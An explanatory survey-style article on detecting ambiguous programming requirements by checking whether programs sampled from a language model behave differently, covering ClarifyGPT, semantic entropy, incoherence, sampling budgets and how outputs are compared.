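# Disagreement among sampled programs as a signal of ambiguous requirements

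## What is an ambiguous requirement, and why generate several programs from it?

A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, can write a working program from a description in ordinary language, which software engineers call a requirement. People write requirements quickly and leave things out. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify whether the smallest or largest element should come first. A human programmer who noticed the gap would probably ask, but the models of the time usually picked an order and wrote the code without asking. The paper proposes a method, also called ClarifyGPT, that has the model write the program several times and asks the user a question if the resulting programs behave differently.

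### Requirements and readings

A *reading* of a requirement is one interpretation of it, and what identifies a reading is behaviour: the output that the program should give for each input. Two people who put their understanding in different words but expect the same outputs everywhere share a reading. A requirement is *ambiguous* if it admits two or more reasonable readings with different behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, write the condition for a requirement $R$ as

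$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R),\ \exists\, x:\quad F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

where $\mathbb{I}(R)$ is the set of plausible interpretations and $F_I(x)$ is the output that interpretation $I$ calls for on input $x$. An $x$ that satisfies this is a *distinguishing input*. For the sorting request, the list [2, 1] will do. The list [5] will not, and neither will any list whose elements are all equal, since both orders return it unchanged. The definition also throws out a good deal of what a linguist would count as ambiguity, because a sentence can have two grammatical structures and still call for only one program.

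Sorting has two obvious readings, but other short requests have more. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) consider a function for the maximum of a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and strings. It could return the largest integer, the largest number of either kind, or the string that comes last alphabetically. In *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, Nandan and Kumar (2025) use three one-line tasks that each have 16 reasonable readings, including "Count the number of integers in data between a and b."

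A requirement can go wrong through unclear wording, through missing detail or through contradiction.

- Unclear wording: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", an example from Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*. From [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] this could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number kept, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone.
- Missing detail: "Find the index of the smallest digit" in a string, from Nandan and Kumar. If the string has no digits, the function might return −1, or the length of the string.
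- Contradiction: "get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only", from Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*.

The line between unclear wording and missing detail is blurry, and papers draw it in different places. Larbi and colleagues separate "ambiguous" from "incomplete" requirements, while Yang and colleagues count missing detail as a kind of ambiguity called "vagueness". The distinction hardly matters for asking a clarifying question, because several different programs fit the text in both cases. No program fits a contradictory requirement. Richter and Papadakis, who use "underspecified" for all three defects, treat each way of resolving the contradiction, such as ignoring one half of it, as a reading. But a contradiction is a mistake by the person who wrote the text, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to guess about a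 mistake the way it guesses about missing detail.

### Drawing programs from a model

Yang and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, whether requirements were ambiguous. The models flagged most of the ambiguous texts, but about half of the texts they flagged were clear. Generating several programs avoids asking the model to judge ambiguity. The model only has to write code, and a computer can then run the programs and compare what they do.

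A language model generates a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same requirement can produce different programs. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over programs, given the requirement. Nobody can write out the full distribution, but one can estimate it by drawing several programs, called *samples*, and counting how often each one occurs.

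A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at the decisive point a model gives a 90% probability to a token that leads to ascending order and 10% to one that leads to descending order. These probabilities are unchanged at $T=1$ and become roughly 94% and 6% at $T=0.8$. At $T=0.2$, descending order turns up about once in 59,000 draws, and its probability approaches zero as $T$ does.

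Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that one of their early code models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt, and at 0.8 with a hundred attempts when one success was enough, because samples at the higher temperature were more varied. Mu and colleagues sample at 0.8, and Richter and Papadakis do so by default. Raising the temperature much further tends to make the code worse. Temperature also only widens or narrows the differences between the probabilities the model already assigns, so if descending order has practically no probability, no usable temperature will produce it.

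Samples have to be compared by their outputs, because their text nearly always differs and most of those differences are irrelevant. One sample may call Python's built-in `sorted(xs)` while another spells out a merge sort over twenty lines, but both return the same list for every input. `sorted(xs, reverse=True)` is almost the same text as `sorted(xs)`, yet it implements the opposite reading of the requirement. When Chen and colleagues scored programs by textual similarity to a reference solution, programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved identically.

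### Whose reading counts

A requirement's reasonable readings, the model's distribution over programs, and the reading the user intended are easy to confuse. The reasonable readings depend on the text and on what competent people would accept as a fair interpretation of it. The distribution depends on the model and its temperature, while the intended reading depends only on the user.

In one of Nandan and Kumar's tasks, the text allowed 16 reasonable readings, the system almost always produced the same one, and the user wanted another. The request was "Find the first vowel in s". Most people would take this to mean the vowel that comes first in the string, which for "tuna" is u. The experiment's target was instead the vowel that comes first in the order a, e, i, o, u, which for "tuna" is a. Nandan and Kumar's prototype, built on the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, let the programmer correct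 outputs along the way, but it still ended with the position-in-the-string program in 95 of 100 runs and never produced the target.

Lahiri's way of putting the difficulty is that nothing except the user can confirm whether a specification is right. Experimenters cannot consult a user about every task, so they borrow an intention from a benchmark, a collection of programming tasks with tests attached. The tests that the model does not see, the *hidden tests*, stand in for what the user wanted. The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the hidden tests. (With several samples per task, one takes the fraction that pass and averages over tasks.)

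Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. HumanEval (Chen et al., 2021) has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function heading, a short description and tests (7.7 on average). MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021), has 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers, with three tests each. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han et al., 2024) contains dated problems from programming contests, so researchers can test a model on only those published after its training data ends.

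HumanEval and MBPP are old benchmarks. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021 solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the early benchmarks as saturated. HumanEval and MBPP remain in use here because other researchers have rewritten their tasks to be deliberately unclear.

The tests are an incomplete record of the intended behavior. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), almost every HumanEval score fell under more thorough tests. The extended version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

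The descriptions also leave out details. Austin and colleagues instructed crowd workers to write descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking questions, but one worker wrote "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle," which doesn't specify whether to count only unit squares or squares of every size. The researchers edited a subset of the descriptions by hand. On 100 tasks with both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% with the edited text, but the editing also fixed some odd function headings and tests, so the gain was not due to clearer wording alone.

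Deliberately unclear versions of a task can also conflict with its hidden tests, which stay the same when the text changes. One HumanEval task asks for the product of the odd digits of a number. Yang and colleagues' vague version drops the word "odd", leaving "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." For 3526, the correct answer under the new text is 180, but the tests still accept only 15. It is hard to read the new sentence as meaning only the odd digits, so the requirement is clear but differs from what the user meant.

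Contradictory versions have a similar problem, because the tests accept only one way of resolving the contradiction. Larbi and colleagues report that GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 73.8% on the original text to 45.1% on incomplete versions, 34.8% on ambiguous ones and 6.7% on contradictory ones. The 6.7% probably reflects the restrictive tests as much as the model's performance.

### The assumption, and four cases

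ClarifyGPT assumes, as Mu and colleagues state, that a clear requirement usually yields programs that behave alike and an unclear one is likely to yield programs that behave differently. Either part of this assumption can fail while the other holds. Sampled programs may behave differently even when the requirement is clear, perhaps because the task is hard and some of them have bugs, and the user then has to answer an unnecessary question. The programs may also behave alike when the requirement is unclear, in which case the user isn't asked to clarify it.

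Yang and colleagues' measurements give a first idea of how well the assumption holds. They drew five samples per requirement and counted the pairs that differed in which tests they passed. For DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval tasks, 6.8% of pairs conflicted on the original text and 17.5% on the ambiguous versions. For GPT-4 the figures were 14.1% and 28.3%. So unclear text does produce more disagreement, as Mu and colleagues expected. But GPT-4's samples conflicted on clear text nearly as often as DeepSeek-V3's did on ambiguous text, and on ambiguous text more than 70% of GPT-4's pairs showed no conflict at all. (The count misses some real differences, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.)

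Whether the samples agree is one matter, and whether any of them implements the intended reading is another. Together they give four cases.

| Do the samples agree? | Does any sample implement the intended reading? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No question, right program |
| No | Yes | A question that can lead to the right program |
| No | No | A question, possibly about the wrong thing |
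| Yes | No | No question, wrong program |

The method is designed for cases where the samples disagree and at least one follows the intended reading. Jia and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-V3 received a requirement that included the words "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". The user wanted both operations, one after the other. Only 10% of the samples did that, while the other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. A program picked at random would usually have been wrong, but some of the samples were correct, and the disagreement showed which words were ambiguous.

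Disagreement helps less when every sample is wrong. Suppose the user wants a list sorted in descending order, but all the samples sort it in ascending order and differ in how they handle an empty list. A question based on that difference will be about empty lists. The user can answer it truthfully and still get the wrong program, unless they also mention the sort order.

A *shared misreading* occurs when the sampled programs agree on a reading that the user did not intend. Jia and colleagues give an example, another case of the duplicates problem, in which the requirement was to delete "repeating" connections in a network. All 20 samples from DeepSeek-V3 kept one copy of each repeated connection. The user wanted no copies kept, as a worked example in the requirement showed. If all 20 programs had followed the intended reading, their outputs would also have matched one another. As Richter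 and Papadakis point out, the samples alone can't distinguish the two situations. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the samples, such as the user's answer, a test or, in this case, the worked example, which all 20 programs failed.

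## How are sampled programs compared to decide whether a requirement is ambiguous?

Comparing what programs do means running them on inputs, and a requirement in ordinary language rarely comes with enough inputs. ClarifyGPT therefore generates its own before comparing the programs.

### ClarifyGPT's consistency check

The language model writes the first inputs, called seeds. Mu and colleagues prompt it for difficult inputs and corner cases, and give it a few requirements with suitable inputs as examples. A language model is useful because inputs often have to meet a condition stated only in the requirement's text. For example, one HumanEval task takes a string of balanced parentheses, which a generator given only the input's type would seldom produce.

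Asking a model for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so a simple program generates more from the seeds by *type-aware mutation*. It picks a random input from the pool, makes one small change that suits the input's data type, adds the result to the pool and repeats until there are enough. It might raise or lower a number by one, or remove, repeat or alter part of a string or an item in a list. From the seed [3, 1, 2], mutation might produce [3, 1], then [3, 1, 1], then [3, 2, 1].

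The model then writes several programs for the requirement at temperature 0.8, and ClarifyGPT runs all of them on all the inputs. If the programs give the same output on every input, ClarifyGPT treats the requirement as clear and returns one of them. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as ambiguous. For the sorting request, a single program that returns [3, 2, 1] where the others return [1, 2, 3] is enough to mark it as ambiguous. ClarifyGPT then groups the programs by their outputs and passes one randomly chosen program from each group to the step that writes the question. With GPT-4, the check marked 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous.

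### Clusters, entropy and incoherence

ClarifyGPT's rule gives a yes or no answer. Later work starts from the same grouping but measures how much the samples disagree. It runs each program $\pi$ on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and lists the outputs in order. Two samples belong to the same *behaviour cluster* if their lists are identical. If $K$ samples fall into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_M$, then cluster $C_i$ contains a share $p_i = |C_i|/K$ of the samples. The clusters depend on the inputs as well as the programs, since adding an input can split a cluster, though it can never merge two.

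*Semantic entropy* measures how the samples spread over the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, is zero when all samples share a cluster and reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, when $M$ clusters are equally large. As Jia and colleagues note, ClarifyGPT's rule amounts to $H > 0$. They drew 20 samples for each HumanEval+ requirement and found an average entropy of 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.21 for GPT-4o. An automated variant of ClarifyGPT, which rewrites the requirements it considers ambiguous, changed 18% of them with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with GPT-4o. Both models received the same requirements, so the gap must come from the models, either from the programs they wrote or from the inputs used to compare them.

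*Incoherence* also takes into account how often the difference shows. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define it as the probability that two independently sampled programs, $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$, give different outputs on a randomly generated input $X$:

$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

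The second form follows from the first. In it, $p_i$ is the model's true probability of producing cluster $i$, $d_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which clusters $i$ and $j$ differ, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. To estimate $I$, Valentin and colleagues draw ten programs and generate 1,000 inputs. For each input, they pick two of the ten programs at random and check whether the outputs match. Because both picks come from the same ten, about one comparison in ten compares a program with itself, which makes the estimate slightly low.

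Suppose ten samples split into clusters of six, three and one. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

Two programs drawn with replacement come from different clusters with probability $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$. If programs from different clusters disagree on only one input in twenty, incoherence is $0.54 \times 0.05 = 0.027$. The table shows a few other cases.

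| Split of ten samples | Inputs on which clusters differ | ClarifyGPT's rule | Entropy (nats) | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | clear | 0 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | all | ambiguous | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 1 in 20 | ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | all | ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.54 |

ClarifyGPT's rule gives the same result for the last three rows, because it treats one odd output from one sample the same as an even split over the function's main purpose. Entropy depends on the number and size of the clusters but not on how far apart they are, so it is identical for the last two rows. Incoherence distinguishes those rows, but it is small when programs differ only on rare inputs. In the earlier task of finding the smallest digit in a string, the user may care a great deal about what to return for a string without digits. If 19 out of 20 random strings contained a digit, though,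 disagreement about the digitless strings would barely raise incoherence. Entropy and incoherence can also rank requirements in opposite orders, as the second and third rows show.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, object that existing measures may treat programs that differ on one input in ten like programs that differ on all of them. This objection applies to entropy and ClarifyGPT's rule, but less to incoherence, which already averages over inputs. Their main measure is $\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j d_{ij}$, which is half of incoherence on the same programs and inputs if outputs can only match or not match. They add partial penalties for crashes and a second measure that compares the alternatives only with the program the user would receive. In the example with differences on one input in twenty, this second measure is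 0.02 if the user receives a program from the cluster of six and 0.045 if they receive the program in a cluster by itself.

### How many samples are enough?

A reading that the model rarely produces may not appear among the samples. If 10% of the model's programs follow a reading, the chance of missing it is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ with ten samples and $0.9^{25} \approx 7\%$ with twenty-five. According to Richter and Papadakis, Mu and colleagues drew 25 samples with GPT-3.5, and later papers used ten and then five as the best models became more expensive.

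How many matching samples would justify the conclusion that there is practically nothing else to find? Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of all behaviour outside the cluster seen so far. The chance that $k$ independent samples all stay inside that cluster is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If we accept a risk $\delta$ of being fooled in this way, we need $(1-\varepsilon)^k \le \delta$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\log(1-\varepsilon)$ is negative, gives

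$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$ the result is 299, so about 300 samples. For $\varepsilon = 10\%$ it is 29. One can also run the formula backwards to see what the usual budgets are worth. At the same 5% risk, ten matching samples rule out other behaviour only if its combined probability is above 26%. Twenty-five bring the figure down to 11%. All of this concerns behaviour on the inputs tried. Even 300 samples will look alike if no input brings out the difference.

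Richter and Papadakis took this formula from Valentin and colleagues, who define a trial differently. Each of their trials draws two new programs and one input, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit on incoherence. The same 299 trials could therefore use 598 programs. In their experiments, Valentin and colleagues save money by drawing ten programs once and comparing them repeatedly. This is sensible, but the guarantee no longer applies, because a thousand comparisons among ten programs can't reveal a reading of the requirement that none of the ten follows.

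Sequential sampling is another way to save money. Richter and Papadakis draw one program at a time, compare it with the first, and stop as soon as the two behave differently. If the model's programs split 60/30/10 and the inputs reveal every difference, this takes about three draws on average. When the samples keep agreeing, the method uses the whole budget, so it saves nothing on the requirements where one would want more samples. Stopping early also leaves only two programs to look at, which show that there is a disagreement but not how common each reading is or whether there is a third.

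Drawing more samples also raises the risk of false alarms if any difference counts as ambiguity. Suppose a requirement is clear, but each sampled program has an independent 3% chance of containing a bug that changes some output. Ten samples will then disagree about 26% of the time, twenty-five about 53% of the time, and three hundred almost always. With enough samples to find rare readings, the comparison rule therefore has to tolerate an occasional buggy program.

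Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *CONTRA*. Their method takes a possible question with two possible answers and has the model write three programs assuming each answer. A difference counts only if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree and the two majority outputs differ, so one faulty program cannot produce it. They tested the method on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with details removed, for which annotators had recorded the questions worth asking. With GPT-5-mini, 36% of the method's questions matched a recorded one. Without the check on the programs' behaviour, this fell to 28%, while the share of recorded questions that the method asked rose from 35% to 39%. So the check removed many pointless questions and a few good ones. In the same test, only 14% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched, although it found 37% of the recorded ones. ClarifyGPT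 generates its questions by a different procedure, so the comparison rule can't explain the whole gap.

### Budget, temperature and inputs in practice

Valentin and colleagues varied these settings with GPT-4o, and Richter and Papadakis did so with GPT-4.1-mini, but their results are not directly comparable. Among tasks with at least one observed wrong output, Valentin and colleagues report the share on which they also observed a disagreement. They call this the detection rate, and higher is better. Richter and Papadakis report the share of all tasks on which the samples all agree and all fail the benchmark's tests, so lower is better. Both used the original task texts, so neither result shows how often a deliberately unclear requirement would be caught.

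| Samples per task | Valentin and colleagues: detection rate, MBPP | Cost | Richter and Papadakis: all agree and all fail, MBPP+ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 | – | – |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 | 19.6% | $0.72 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 | 11.1% | $1.44 |
| 25 | 77% | $22.03 | 8.5% | $3.59 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 | – | – |

In both experiments, the early samples provide most of the benefit. A second sample reveals 40% of the problems that Valentin and colleagues could have detected, while going from ten samples to fifty costs five times as much and adds about nine percentage points. On HumanEval, the detection rate was 70% at ten samples, 83% at twenty-five and 82% at fifty. On the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the share of tasks on which all samples agreed and failed fell from 52% at five samples to 26% at twenty-five. For a more expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Richter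 and Papadakis put the total cost of the 378 MBPP+ tasks at about $13 with ten samples per task and $391 with 300, the latter being roughly a dollar per requirement.

Raising the temperature takes almost no extra compute. Going from 0.2 to 1.0 raised the detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%, and lowered Richter and Papadakis's figure from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP+ and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Part of this improvement may be less useful than it looks, because a higher temperature also produces more stray bugs, and a stray bug in one program counts as a success on both measures. It can raise the detection rate by adding a task with both an error and a disagreement, and it can turn what would have been a unanimous failure into a disagreement. The disagreement need not reveal another reading of the requirement in either case. The same caution applies to larger sample budgets.

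The number of inputs made less difference. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 increased the detection rate on MBPP from 68% to 74%. He, Sharma and David tried between 10 and 1,000 inputs on 50 LiveCodeBench tasks and found no trend in how well disagreement predicted whether a program was correct. This is probably because the differences that go with incorrect programs on these tasks tend to show on many inputs. A small number of inputs can still miss rarer differences, such as those caused by a requirement that is ambiguous only about empty lists. Ten random inputs will miss a difference that shows on one input in twenty about 60% of the time, while a hundred will almost never miss it. Extra inputs require no extra model calls, but running the programs on LiveCodeBench took about 20 seconds per task with 1,000 inputs and under 3 seconds with ten.

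The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own inputs with 1,000 generated ones and repeated the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the unclear versions of the tasks. On most benchmarks, the share of tasks on which all samples agreed and failed rose slightly, by 3% to 14% of its earlier value, because the generated inputs separated wrong programs less well. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell by almost half. Richter and Papadakis suggest that the generated inputs fit the model's understanding of those tasks better. Another possibility is that some generated inputs broke the contest problems' input limits, and the programs differed on cases that no contestant would have to handle.

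Some methods search for a distinguishing input more deliberately than by changing inputs at random. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, run one of the samples on a stream of mutated inputs, record which parts of its code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach something new. This is good at finding special cases in that sample, but special cases that exist only in another sample do not guide the search. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, works out the condition for each path through the code, and uses a solver to find a value on which two programs differ. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) rates this as more reliable than the self-validation step in its own method. He, Sharma and David avoided it because of the computation it requires.

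### When do two outputs count as the same?

Whoever writes the comparison has to decide which outputs count as different, and each decision can create or hide disagreements between the programs.

The most common difficulty in comparing outputs is that some programs raise exceptions. Given a string without digits, for example, one program may return −1 while another stops with an error. Ignoring inputs that cause errors would hide this disagreement, so He, Sharma and David treat the type of error as an outcome. On each input, their graded measures give a pair of programs the full penalty of 1 if only one crashes, 0.8 if they crash with different errors, and 0.6 if they crash with the same error. Matching errors are still penalized because programs can fail in the same way for different reasons. Fitting these penalties to data changed the results very little. He, Wang and colleagues first require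 the programs' exit codes to match, and compare error messages only if both programs failed, because successful programs may print harmless warnings. Researchers must also decide whether running out of time counts as an outcome. If it does, a short limit will make a slow program count as different from a fast one that computes the same thing. Valentin and colleagues allow 60 seconds, while He, Sharma and David allow a fifth of a second per input.

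Computers store decimal numbers approximately, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may not match exactly. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. The usual remedy is to count outputs as equal if they differ by no more than a small tolerance, say one part in a million. But a tolerance can hide a real disagreement about rounding. It also makes clusters less well defined, because output A may be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C.

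Comparing outputs exactly can cause the opposite error, reporting an ambiguity that the user doesn't care about. If the requirement asks for the distinct values in a list, for example, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] may be equally good answers. But ignoring order altogether would make ascending and descending sorts look identical. Even simple clean-up can hide differences that matter. He, Wang and colleagues strip trailing spaces and convert every output to text before they compare it, which makes the number 1 equal to the string "1". The comparison can then miss an ambiguity about whether a function should return a number or a string.

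Some Python functions change the list they receive instead of returning a new one. For example, `xs.sort()` rearranges `xs` and returns `None`. Each sampled program therefore needs its own copy of the input list, because otherwise it may receive one that an earlier program has already sorted. The comparison should also include the list after the call. If half the samples sort in place in ascending order and the other half in descending order, they all return `None`, and comparing only return values would put them in one cluster.

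Mutation can also turn a valid input into an invalid one. For example, removing one character from "(()())" leaves the parentheses unbalanced. The requirement doesn't cover such strings, so correct programs may handle them differently, and ClarifyGPT's rule then triggers a question to the user about inputs that never occur. Fang and colleagues ask the model for at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers to the question. This relies on the model's judgement of what is valid, which may be wrong if the model has misunderstood the requirement. He, Sharma and David instead measure the share of inputs on which at least one sample runs without crashing. An input that crashes every program reveals almost nothing about how the programs differ, but an input that crashes only some of them might be invalid or might be a case that the requirement should have covered.

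Exact comparison of outputs can fail on larger tasks. BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that call on many software libraries, includes programs with random steps and requirements that several different outputs satisfy. He, Sharma and David found exact matching too brittle there, so they grouped programs by which conditions of the specification their outputs met. Disagreement still predicted incorrect programs, though much less well than on short functions. This method needs a specification from which to take the conditions, and it ignores differences that the specification doesn't mention, even though the ambiguity may well lie in those differences.

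Finally, some code is hard to run. Mu and colleagues say that ClarifyGPT does not suit programs that take images or files as input, and may not work well with programs that return no value, such as those that train a neural network. Even an ordinary function needs a wrapper, a small program that turns random data into suitable arguments. He, Wang and colleagues have a language model write the wrapper, and give up on the comparison if it fails. For changes to existing software, Fang and colleagues built an add-on to the coding assistant Claude Code that compares two versions instead of many. Claude Opus 5 writes an alternative to the change just made, along with one test, and the add-on runs the test on both versions in separate copies of the software. If the current version passes and the alternative runs but fails the test, the developer has a concrete difference to decide on. If both pass,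 they may still differ in behavior the test does not cover.

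## Does disagreement show that the requirement is unclear, or only that the model is unsure?

Suppose a requirement asks for the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount. This has one sensible reading when the coins can make the amount. A tempting but incorrect shortcut is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the shortcut uses three coins (4, 1, 1) when two would do (3, 3). If half of a model's sampled programs take the shortcut and half find the true minimum, they form two equal behaviour clusters, just as they would if the requirement had two readings. ClarifyGPT would then ask the user to clarify a requirement that was already clear.

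The same function can produce disagreement in other ways. One sample may have an ordinary bug, such as a loop that stops a step early. Mutating the inputs may produce an amount of −5, which no caller would pass, and some programs will return 0 while others crash. The inputs may also include an amount of 2 when the only coin is worth 3. The user needs to settle only this last case, because the requirement doesn't specify what to return when no combination works.

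### Model uncertainty and task ambiguity

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) defines ambiguity and model uncertainty separately. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of programs that satisfy everything the requirement states, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ the set that the user would accept. The task is ambiguous if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all of $\mathcal{H}^*$ plus other programs, because a program can then meet the stated requirement and still not be what the user wants. Model uncertainty is the spread of the distribution from which the model draws its programs.

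Sampling measures only the model's uncertainty. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model can be very uncertain about an unambiguous task because it makes things up or finds the problem too hard. A model can also be nearly certain about an ambiguous task, as in the earlier first-vowel experiment.

Their definition of ambiguity depends on the user as well as the text. If a user doesn't mind which way a list is sorted, "sort a list" isn't ambiguous for them, because they would accept either order. It is still ambiguous under Yang and colleagues' definition, because two plausible readings call for different outputs. Asking this user about the order would identify a real difference between the readings, but the answer wouldn't change which programs they accept.

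*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) further divides the model's uncertainty into gaps in knowledge and the randomness of drawing tokens. In the coin example, the shortcut probably reflects a gap in knowledge, while the loop that stops early may be an unlucky draw. Taking the most common behaviour among the samples will usually get rid of an unlucky draw, but fixing a shortcut that half the samples share requires a better model or a test that catches it. Neither remedy shows what the user wants the function to do when no combination of coins works.

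### Disagreement as evidence of error

When no tests are available, other researchers compare sampled programs to estimate whether the code is correct. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) computes semantic entropy and proposes withholding the program when the entropy exceeds a threshold. Given the same entropy, ClarifyGPT would ask a question about the requirement.

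Valentin and colleagues prove a result that supports treating disagreement as a sign of error. They assume that each task has a correct function $f^*$, which gives one right output for each input. The *error* is the probability that a sampled program $\Pi$ gives a wrong output on a randomly generated input $X$:

$$E = P\big(\Pi(X) \neq f^*(X)\big)$$

Their inequality states that incoherence, $I$, is at most twice the error. To prove it, draw two programs and an input. If the two outputs differ, they can't both equal $f^*(X)$, so at least one program is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one of the two is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of two events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each program is wrong with probability $E$, since both come from the same distribution, and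 so

$$I \;\le\; P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big) + P\big(\Pi_2(X) \neq f^*(X)\big) = 2E.$$

In the earlier example, ten samples form clusters of six, three and one, and programs from different clusters differ on every input. Incoherence is 0.54 regardless of which cluster, if any, is right, so the error must be at least 27%. The actual error is 40% if the cluster of six is right, 70% if the cluster of three is right, 90% if the single program is right and 100% if none is.

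Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives, because incoherence must be zero if the error is zero. This holds if each input has one correct output, but some requirements allow several. For example, a function may be required to return any two numbers from a list that add up to a target. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and the target 5, one program may return 1 and 4 and another 2 and 3. The outputs differ and both are correct, so the first step of the proof fails. The same problem arises with the user who would accept either sort order, and He, Sharma and David met it on BigCodeBench.

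Even where the inequality holds, it doesn't show what caused the error. A program that follows an unintended reading is wrong in the same sense as a program with a bug, since both differ from $f^*$. The guarantee also applies to the samples as a group, so the particular program the user receives may still be correct.

The inequality also puts no upper limit on the error. If every sample computes the same wrong function, incoherence is 0 and the error can be 100%. For a function that returns only true or false, and on which samples err independently with the same probability $e$ on every input, incoherence is $2e(1-e)$. This is 0.18 whether the samples are wrong 10% or 90% of the time.

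### What 16 models' disagreements revealed

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on HumanEval and 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. For each task, they sampled ten programs at temperature 0.6, compared them as described earlier, and measured the error against a reference program. Among tasks with an observed error, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, averaged over the models.

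The tasks with no disagreement are more worrying. On MBPP, their mean error was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks, so even when ten programs matched on everything the researchers tried, their outputs were still wrong about a fifth of the time. On HumanEval, the mean error was 5% on tasks with no disagreement and 11% over all tasks. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions leave more to guess than HumanEval's, which may explain some of the difference, though Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some reference programs may be wrong.

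The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the results on MBPP:

| Model | Mean error | Mean incoherence | Tasks with errors on which samples disagreed | Mean error where no disagreement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 29.8% | 94% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 11.2% | 72% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 8.1% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27% | 5.8% | 48% | 21% |
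| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 4.5% | 40% | 22% |
| Mean of all 16 | 30% | 12.0% | 69% | 19% |

Claude 4 Sonnet made fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but its samples disagreed on a far smaller share of the tasks it got wrong. The gap was wider on HumanEval, at 28% for Claude and 92% for Llama. Given Claude's incoherence on MBPP, the inequality guarantees only that its error is at least about 2%, but its actual error was 27%. Agreement among Claude's samples was also weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among Llama's (last column), probably because Llama's samples agreed only on the easiest tasks.

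Disagreement is more reliable for comparing models than for judging a single program. Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks without disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the number of tasks without errors. The rank correlations were 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

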